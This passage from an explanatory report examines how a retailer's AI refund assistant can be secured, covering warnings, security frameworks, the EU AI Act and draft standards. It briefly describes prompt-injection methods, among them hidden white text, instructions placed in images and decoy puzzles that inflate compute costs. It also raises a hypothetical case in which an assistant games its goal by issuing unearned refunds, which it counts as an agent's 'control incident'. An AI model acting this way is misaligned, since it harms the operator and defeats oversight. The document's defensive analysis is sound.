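The studies of teaching people about AI are smaller and don't involve attacks. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots fail and practised judging their answers. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. After a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time,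 compared with 27.9% for the others. The study covered 116 pupils, and the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individuals, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students to read either a text about ChatGPT's limitations or a shorter general one. The first group accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong answers to maths puzzles, compared with 56% in the second group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the first group also rejected 37% of its correct answers, compared with 19% in the second, so the text may have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

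Practice might explain why the workshop worked better than the text, although the two studies differ in many other ways. The retailer could test this cheaply by showing some employees real examples of malicious emails and giving others only a written warning.

### Do warnings work?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the retailer's problem. The researchers secretly compromised an AI agent and asked 303 people to use it for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% detected the deception. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on the screen and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task.

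Even the best warning failed three times out of four. It helped most when the answer was easy to check. The interrupting alert raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about a different danger, sycophancy, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Banners warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations. The banners didn't reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the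 confidence intervals don't rule out a small effect. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect, even on trust.

General warnings to be suspicious of AI may do harm. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments in which people classified images using faulty AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance.

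Better timing may help. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that appeared in an imitation of ChatGPT when students were about to disclose personal information. The panel encouraged them to pause and helped them protect their data. Unlike the people with the compromised agent, these students could see the problem and fix it themselves.

### Who can reduce the risk?

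Critics object that warnings move responsibility to people who can't do anything about the danger. A customer can't inspect the assistant's instructions, and an employee can't see white text on a white background. But once the company has displayed a notice, it can blame whoever ignored it. Arun Vishwanath, who studies human behaviour and security, made a similar complaint to Cybersecurity Dive about employers who repeat ineffective training and then blame their staff.

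This objection applies to ETSI's provision on unresolved threats, because end-users who are warned about a threat may be no more able to fix it than the developer was.

Asking people to approve each action can have the same result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed every action automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. All the reports describe failures, so they don't show how often human approval works.

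The usual reply is that safe design has to come first. The retailer can delete hidden text, cap refunds and keep addresses away from the assistant without relying on anyone to be vigilant. It can then warn people only about things they can act on. For example, "Our assistant will never ask for your card number" helps customers recognise a fraudulent message.

However well a system is designed, staff still need judgement, because software can block some uploads but won't recognise every confidential sentence they might paste into a chatbot. Customers also deserve to know about a risk they can't reduce, because they may prefer to telephone. That is a good reason to publish the notice, but the retailer shouldn't count it as a control. If the retailer rated the malicious email 4 for likelihood in its threat model before publishing the notice, it should keep that rating unless a test shows otherwise.

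## Why is following a framework not enough?

The retailer can satisfy an ETSI provision by putting a notice on its contact page, even if the notice doesn't prevent any bad refunds. People usually summarize this problem as "compliance is not security", but the slogan covers four different failures.

A framework can leave a risk out. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven groups of frameworks and laws and found that none requires a supplier to let customers check which model answered their request. The retailer could follow any of them and still not notice that the model company had switched to a cheaper model.

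A framework can also mention a risk too vaguely for anyone to act on it. Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) give the example of "acceptable limits", a term that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves undefined. One retailer might accept a 1% success rate for malicious emails and another 10%, and both could say they were within acceptable limits.

The third failure is following a clear requirement only on paper. Suppose the retailer's incident plan names the manager who can switch off the refund tool, but she left in March and nobody has ever tested the switch. An assessor who only reads the plan will approve it.

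Finally, a control can be too weak even when a company applies it properly. In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's experiment, about 15% of attacks still succeeded after the researchers added both their defences.

Editing the framework's text can fix two of these failures, by adding an entry for a missing risk or a number to a vague one. The other two lie outside the text, so someone has to inspect the company to find a plan that nobody follows and attack the system to find a weak control.

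### An audit of three governance documents

Madhavan and colleagues looked for failures in the text. Their paper, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed".

Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a data protection toolkit for AI from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded every "security concern", which they defined as a recommendation or policy that could compromise security if someone implemented it as written. They found 136 and rated the likelihood and severity of each. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mostly the more serious ones.

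The researchers found 78 concerns in NIST's framework and rated 69.23% of them high or extremely high. Every concern counts as unaddressed by definition, so the percentage shows how serious the researchers thought the concerns were. It doesn't measure how many risks the framework covers, so it doesn't mean that NIST missed more than two-thirds of the known risks of AI. If NIST fixed 77 of the 78 concerns and left one with a high rating, its score would get worse, rising to 100%.

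The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80% |

The paper rates concerns with a matrix in one place and a numerical score in another, which might explain the difference. But its discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

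Two of the other metrics are less informative than they seem. One of them, the "root cause vulnerability score", is the share of a document's total risk that comes from one cause, such as ambiguous wording. The shares add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. Madhavan and colleagues report averages of 0.25 for NIST and the ICO, which each had four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which had three. They treat ALTAI's higher average as a sign of weakness, although it only reflects the smaller number of causes.

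The "attack vector potential index" combines each cause's share of the concerns with its share of the risk. ALTAI has the worst score, 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the ICO and 0.29 for NIST. All three scores can be reproduced using only the number of concerns under each cause. ALTAI's 28 concerns divide into 19, 5 and 4, and (19² + 5² + 4²) ÷ 28² = 0.51. The index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are under one cause, which has little to do with attacks, so a document with a single trivial flaw would get the worst possible score, 1.

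The choice of documents also matters, because none of the three is a dedicated security standard. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this about ALTAI and the ICO toolkit, and say they are criticising companies that use such documents as security guides. That criticism is fair, but they don't measure how many companies do this. They illustrate the gaps in NIST's framework with cases such as the Anthem data breach of 2015 and the Cloudflare leak of 2017. NIST didn't publish the framework until 2023, so these cases can't show whether following it prevents harm.

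The definition of a concern also left plenty of room for judgement. The researchers first classed the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer as unenforceable, then changed their minds when the experts pointed out that a company can document the consultation. The close agreement among the five researchers shows only that they applied the definition in the same way.

The audit is still useful as a list of vague passages. Of the 136 concerns, 60 were about processes described in too little detail and 33 were about ambiguous specifications. Dedicated security standards have similar problems. In 2020, Stevens and colleagues found 148 issues in three US digital-security standards, using a method that Madhavan and colleagues later adapted.

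### Comparing frameworks with a list of goals

A researcher needs a list from outside a framework to measure what the framework omits. Zhou and colleagues drew up six security goals for models that companies sell as online services, like the one the retailer uses. They checked the frameworks against these goals and sorted 120 studies of attacks and defences by goal. A study can count towards more than one goal. The table uses OWASP's 2025 list because their review did.

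| Goal | What it means for the retailer | Treatment in the frameworks | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of the model and application | Strangers can't read the system prompt | OWASP covers it; NIST's generative AI profile does in part | 25 |
| Confidentiality of users' data | Customers' addresses stay private | OWASP and NIST's profile cover it | 46 |
| Behavioural integrity | The assistant follows the returns policy, whatever an email says | OWASP and NIST's profile cover it | 53 |
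| Service integrity | The model company runs the promised model and bills correctly | Only in part, mainly through entries on the supply chain | 7 |
| Availability and cost | An attacker can't run up the bill | OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance list it; NIST's profile doesn't | 5 |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace a text to the model that wrote it | NIST's profile covers it; the Alliance does in part | 5 |

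The frameworks cover service integrity least. They deal with malicious components, but not with a seemingly honest supplier that delivers something other than what the customer bought. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies that were running Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of the 31 endpoints tested, the outputs differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. The differences don't necessarily mean fraud, since a company may compress a model to save money. But if the retailer tested one version and its customers get another, the test results may no longer apply.

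By contrast, three of the frameworks list resource abuse, but none of the 50 defences in the review addresses it. These attacks can be cheap to carry out. In one, the attacker hides a decoy puzzle in a document that the model will retrieve. The model still gives the same answer but takes up to 46 times as long, which raises the computing bill for whoever pays for the model.

The retailer could still set a monthly spending limit. The review includes only published studies with a formal or experimental evaluation, and a measure this simple doesn't need a published study. A limit would cap the bill, but once an attacker had used it up, honest customers would have no assistant. The research lacks a tested way to stop the attack while keeping the service running.

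The low counts for some goals are also partly due to how the studies were collected. Zhou and colleagues warn that recent work is underrepresented, and they chose the six goals themselves. Still, their method could have shown that a framework covered everything on the list, whereas the 69.23% figure doesn't measure coverage.

### Limits specific to generative AI

A longer framework would fix some of these omissions, but it would not fix prompt injection, which no known defence stops completely. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences meant to control a model's behaviour, and only five had been fully tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and changes tactics to get round it. When outside researchers ran such tests, they got past most of the defences that rely on a model to recognise malicious text.

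Defences built into the application's structure are more reliable because they don't depend on the model's judgement, but they make the application less flexible. The retailer's £50 limit, for example, also prevents the assistant from refunding a £60 kettle. A framework can require limits like this, but nobody knows how to build a model that can't be fooled, so a framework can't require one.

A second difficulty is that the model may change after the assessment. Suppose the model company releases a new version, and the success rate of malicious emails rises from 3% to 10%. With three emails allowed per order, a gang's chance of getting each refund rises from about 9% to 27%. Over 400 orders, its expected takings rise from about £1,750 to about £5,400. The retailer's documents, limits and certificate could all stay the same.

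Guidance written for chatbots is also inadequate for agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) asked companies and researchers what was new about securing agents and whether existing cybersecurity practices might sometimes be inappropriate for them. It excluded chatbots that don't act autonomously and focused on systems that make lasting changes outside themselves. The retailer's assistant became such a system when it got the refund tool.

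Some of NIST's questions cover problems that a chatbot checklist would miss. NIST asked how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, including sequences of them. Looking up a customer's address and sending an email can each be harmless, but doing one after the other may disclose the address to a thief. The retailer might recover a mistaken refund, but it can't undo that disclosure. NIST also asked about agents that deal with other agents, which would matter if the assistant began negotiating with a courier's agent over lost parcels.

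*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who asked for this. Extending the frameworks would save money for large companies that have already built their security programmes around NIST's documents, but it would also save money for the retailer.

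### Harm without an attacker

Most security frameworks assume an attacker. But NIST also asked about models that can cause harm without being compromised, through "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. If the retailer told its assistant to close complaints as quickly as possible, the assistant might learn to issue £50 refunds because they close almost any complaint. No thief would be involved, and each payment would pass the refund code's checks.

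AI companies share this concern. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, puts "rogue action" first among its four main security concerns about agents.

In October, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, named such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules, which may be implicit, or its security measures. Unauthorised payments are one example. The agencies exclude actions caused mainly by prompt injection, because in that case an attacker gave the instructions.

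If the assistant makes two identical bad refunds, one could be an attack and the other a control incident. The retailer may not know which is which until someone has read the emails behind them. The two need different fixes, since a filter for malicious text would not stop an assistant that has learned to give refunds to end complaints.

The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A refund assistant is a much simpler system, but the retailer could still use the idea of a "near-miss", an event that could easily have become an incident. If the assistant requests a £5,000 refund and the code refuses it, the retailer loses nothing, but it should find out why the assistant made the request.

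### Do frameworks reduce incidents?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and malware protection.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the scheme caused the difference. Companies that seek a certificate may already have been more careful. Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents, since a company may not claim for a small loss or notice a theft. A fairer test would be to offer free certification to a large group of similar companies, randomly choose which get it this year and which next year, and compare their incidents before the second group is certified.

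Even if the whole 92% were due to the scheme, only part of the benefit would carry over to the refund assistant. The five controls would help protect the retailer's servers and staff accounts, but would do little about a customer's email that the assistant is supposed to read. Cyber Essentials also requires specific measures that have been in use for decades, whereas much AI guidance leaves a company to assess its own risks and choose its own measures. That approach might work much less well.

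There seems to be no comparable figure for any AI security framework. ETSI adopted its standard only a year ago, and OWASP's incident records don't show which companies were following a framework.

The frameworks are still worth using, although the lack of evidence means that claims about them should be modest. Many failures are mundane and preventable, such as a refund tool that can also change prices, and following a baseline means that somebody checks for them. An organisation doesn't need a randomised trial to justify removing the tool's permission to change prices.

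A written baseline also makes omissions visible. Madhavan and colleagues could find vague passages in NIST's framework because NIST had published it. Nobody can check a security chief's unwritten habits in the same way. If the retailer records that it hasn't met a provision, a director or customer can ask why.

Critics, including Madhavan and colleagues, reply that a baseline gives companies a false sense of security. Their audit covers documents and doesn't measure what anyone at a company believes, but the danger is still plausible. A manager with one programmer and a deadline may choose the task that improves a compliance report over the one that stops more theft. The best protection is to report test results next to the list of provisions, so that a company can't look safe just by completing the list.

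### What the retailer has to add

The retailer's own tests come first, since no framework can show how often attacks on its assistant succeed. The 300 malicious emails were a start, but the testers should write some of the next batch knowing exactly how the defences work. If the software removes white text, for instance, they can try putting the instruction in an attached photograph. They should also test for harm that doesn't involve an attacker, by sending ordinary complaints that don't deserve a refund and counting how many get one.

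Monitoring has to continue after launch. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, lists security after deployment as one of three unresolved challenges. As a simple check, the retailer could send 50 malicious emails every night to a copy of the assistant that can't make real payments, and raise an alarm if five or more succeed. At the usual 3% success rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every two months. If a new model raised the rate to 10%, the alarm would have a 57% chance of going off on the first night and 92% within three nights. These figures assume that each email succeeds or fails independently of the others. The retailer would also need to replace old test emails regularly, because thieves will invent new attacks.

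An alarm helps only if staff know what to do next. The three agencies recommend drills, criteria for judging how serious an incident is, and a way for outsiders to report one. The retailer's plan could be to turn off the refund tool, save the logs before they are deleted, find every order the same trick might have affected, and call the model company. The retailer should agree with the model company in advance on what the model company will provide, because each holds only part of the evidence. Responsibilities are still unsettled across the industry. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying them as an area for future work.

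Somebody also needs the authority to stop the assistant, including at night and on weekends. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. The off switch should be in ordinary code, and staff should test it before they need it. The retailer can keep answering customers' questions while the refund tool is off.

The system's savings of £90,000 a year come to only about £250 a day, though the annual figure may make the person on duty hesitate to stop it. Turning off refunds for a weekend would cost about £500 in staff time, while an attack that reached the daily limit on both days would cost £4,000. Leaving aside the inconvenience to honest customers, using the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above about one in eight.

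## How do the frameworks relate to the law?

No regulator can fine the retailer just for ignoring OWASP's list or the ETSI standard, but legislatures, customers and courts can attach legal consequences to voluntary documents like these.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

The most formal way for a framework to gain legal weight is to be cited as a harmonised standard. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard that supports a particular EU law, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

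A statute can also reward companies for following a framework, as Ohio's did for ordinary cybersecurity in 2018. The statute doesn't require companies to follow one, but it gives those that do a defence if hackers steal personal data and the victims sue. To use it, a company must show that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

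The frameworks are most likely to affect the retailer through contracts. Suppose it buys a chatbot from a supplier who promises to meet the ETSI standard, and the supplier then releases a new version without a security assessment. If thieves exploit a flaw that the assessment would have found, the retailer can sue for breach of contract, although no statute required the assessment. Public bodies can set similar conditions when they buy. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an expected baseline.

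Finally, when a law requires only "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, as many do, courts and regulators can use a framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Article 32 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk. A company can cite its adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme as one element in showing that it complied, but that adherence doesn't prove compliance on its own.

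Following common practice may not be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time didn't carry radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same logic, a company that met ETSI's testing provision by sending 20 emails could still lose a negligence case if a careful company would have sent 300.

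### When is a generative AI application high-risk?

The EU's AI Act can apply to a British retailer, because it covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a company that uses a system. These roles roughly match ETSI's developer and system operator, and the retailer is again both.

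The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose, so the same generative model can be part of a high-risk system or a lower-risk one. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. Answering customers' questions about returns isn't on the list, but the retailer would have a high-risk system if it used the same model to rank job applicants or to decide which customers could pay in instalments.

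The Act makes an exception for minor tasks that don't materially influence a decision. A tool that only copies applicants' details from their CVs into a standard form might qualify, but a tool that profiles people can't. A company that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning before launch.

AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. This applies if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act, narrowed the category. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

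An application can become high-risk after launch if someone finds a new use for it. If the retailer had bought its assistant as a finished product and the personnel department began using it to rank job applicants, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the original supplier would have to hand over technical documentation, describe the known ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the retailer would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, so the personnel department should read the contract before using the assistant this way.

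### What Article 15 requires, and from when

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

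Article 15 surely covers attacks such as hidden text in a CV that tells the model to recommend the applicant. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the hidden text is an outsider's attempt to alter the system's output. The Act sets no maximum success rate for such attacks. A provider that breaks its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

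These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the standards that were supposed to explain them were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
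| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Systems already on the market at the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply from launch.

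The exemption may not last long for generative AI, because model companies regularly withdraw old models. Authorities will have to decide whether replacing the model is a significant change in design.

### What applies to general-purpose models?

Any company that provides a general-purpose model has duties under the Act, whatever its customers do with the model. It must document the model and give information to the companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models, the machines they run on and the buildings that house those machines. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

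These duties make the model's weights harder to steal, but they don't stop a customer's email from misleading the retailer's assistant. The model company can't fix a refund tool that has no spending limit.

Model companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk. A company that follows the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. Its management bodies must ensure that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

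The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of that date, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which along with ETSI are the recognised European standards bodies, to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers a provider's quality management system, so following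 it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

The standard meant for Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The text CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more specific than ETSI's baseline in some ways. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection and has separate sections on testing with simulated attacks, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing.

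The draft's structure closely follows Article 15. It gives each of the five problems named in the Act its own measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The draft covers threats to generative AI in one section with no subsections, which starts on page 35 and ends before the next chapter starts on page 36. That is very little space for the kind of system most companies are now buying, although some of the measures against other malicious inputs may also help against these threats.

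The draft also lets providers replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This is sensible because defences change quickly, but two companies could follow the standard and have quite different protection. According to the draft's introduction, no set of measures can eliminate every risk, so even a company with a presumption of conformity may have a system that attackers can fool.

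On 7 May 2026, the draft went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. The German announcement, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), set a deadline of 15 July for comments. On 21 October, European Parliament Research still described every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development. The draft's catalogue entry, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

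The presumption will apply only once the Commission cites the published standard. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed publication for 4 August, and the Commission announced the citation 11 weeks later. If prEN 18282 were published on schedule and cited after the same interval, the citation would come in late March 2027, about eight months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. Given the missed deadlines, a provider would be unwise to wait for it.

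The effort to save time could also affect quality. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the enquiry goes well, with any comments left for the next version. The first edition could therefore be published unchanged and gain legal force even if experts complained that its section on generative AI was too thin. Skipping the vote isn't automatic, though, and EN 18286 did go to a final vote.

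A harmonised standard largely determines what a law means in practice, so outsiders have reason to care how committees write these texts. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the text is also a problem, since a small company that wanted to comment on prEN 18282 in Germany could have to pay at least €149.80 for a copy.

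### Why ETSI's standard and an ISO certificate don't give the presumption

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for harmonised standards to CEN and CENELEC, and it hasn't cited EN 304 223 in the Official Journal for the Act. A recruitment company could meet all 72 of the standard's provisions and still have to show for itself that it complies with Article 15, though its asset inventory and test results would be useful evidence.

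ETSI can write harmonised standards when the Commission asks for them. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reports that in August ETSI began approving 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first publication under that law on 18 November. EN 304 223 lacks the citation, which is unrelated to its quality.

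An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that a provider must complete before a high-risk system goes on the market. In this assessment, the provider shows that the particular system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment tools and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

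An outside auditor for the voluntary certificate examines how the company manages AI, whereas the law requires an individual system to be accurate, robust and secure. A buyer might reasonably find the certificate more reassuring, because the legal procedure often involves no outside auditor, but Dhiman calls it a "category error with liability consequences" to treat the certificate as evidence of compliance with the Act. Even for quality management, CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act, although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed.

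Some systems need an outside assessor, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices. AI in regulated products generally follows the product's existing assessment procedure. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue that the resulting classification doesn't adequately reflect risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors and so has an interest in how much the law relies on them. Their objection is still plausible, because the people who wrote a procedure for lifts had no reason to think about malicious text.

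### Where a crosswalk misleads

Crosswalks make these mistakes easy because items in the same row look equivalent. One row of Dhiman's own crosswalk matches Article 15 with three of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient", and with ISO/IEC 42001's "lifecycle and security controls". The ISO standard has no group of security controls, but a reader would assume from this row that it does.

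The row is more misleading when a company has a real result to interpret. Suppose the retailer builds a tool to shortlist job applicants and tests it with 300 CVs containing hidden instructions. Nine unqualified applicants reach the shortlist, a rate of 3%.

| Document | What the retailer does with the 3% | Who decides whether 3% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Records it and chooses a response | The retailer |
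| ISO/IEC 42001 | Compares it with its own risk criteria and has a manager accept what remains | The retailer, while an auditor checks that it followed its process |
| EU AI Act | Puts it in the technical documentation and explains why its protection is appropriate | The retailer at first, but an authority or court can disagree |

The retailer could use the same test report for all three documents, and avoiding duplicate work is the best reason to use a crosswalk. But it can't satisfy the Act by showing that 3% is within its own risk appetite, because the Act protects the honest applicants who lose an interview to a cheat, and their loss doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts.

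The documents can also differ on whether a system is risky. The shortlisting tool is legally high-risk even if every attack on it fails, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The refund assistant could lose £2,000 a day and still not be high-risk under the Act. Dhiman advises companies to record each rating separately. If a consultant averaged them into "medium", the retailer might skip duties that still apply in full under the Act.

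Dhiman also warns that the correspondence is rarely one to one. A company-wide policy on data quality might satisfy an ISO auditor, but the Act requires evidence about the data behind one system. He hasn't tested his method in a real company, so the savings he expects from a shared set of controls are unproven, though this doesn't affect his point about legal status.

### Legal duties of boards and staff

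The AI Act places duties on companies, but other laws place duties on directors personally. In Britain, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every director to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. The government's Cyber Governance Code isn't binding, but a shareholder suing over a severely damaging leak could use it to argue that a careful director would have asked for test results.

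The EU's NIS2 directive applies to medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Their management bodies must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. NIS2 usually doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods, but it does cover an online marketplace for other traders if it is large enough. The directive doesn't single out AI, but if an AI assistant can read the order database, the assistant's security is part of what the directors approve.

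A stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. It also specifies terms for contracts with technology suppliers, including help when an incident occurs, so a bank couldn't accept a chatbot supplier that offered to discuss an incident only after finishing its own investigation.

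The Cyber Resilience Act affects companies that sell software or connected devices, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. The retailer's website probably isn't such a product, but a phone app might be. The Digital Omnibus confirms that when a high-risk AI system falls under both this law and the AI Act, authorities treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements (Article 15) if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity has to cover those requirements, including protection against attacks specific to AI.

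One duty in the AI Act covers the staff who work with the refund assistant, whatever the system's level of risk. Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they must "take measures to support" its development, taking into account people's knowledge and how they will use the system, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The retailer could probably comply with a short course. The studies of phishing training suggest that such a course may do little to change employees' behaviour, so the retailer shouldn't treat compliance with Article 4 as a defence against attacks.

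Companies listed in the United States also have to tell investors about cybersecurity. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a US company must disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Its annual report must describe how it manages cyber risks and how the board oversees them. The rules don't require companies to use a framework, but any claim to follow one must be true.

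In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major breach. It alleged, among other things, that the company's website misled investors by stating that SolarWinds followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. SolarWinds avoided liability, but only after two years of litigation. Before a board announces that its company aligns with a framework, it should ask which parts the company has put into practice.

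### State defences and federal bills in the United States

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known example of a law that rewarded companies for following an AI framework. It dealt with discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Complying with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework gave a company accused of a violation a defence only if it had also found and fixed the problem through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review.

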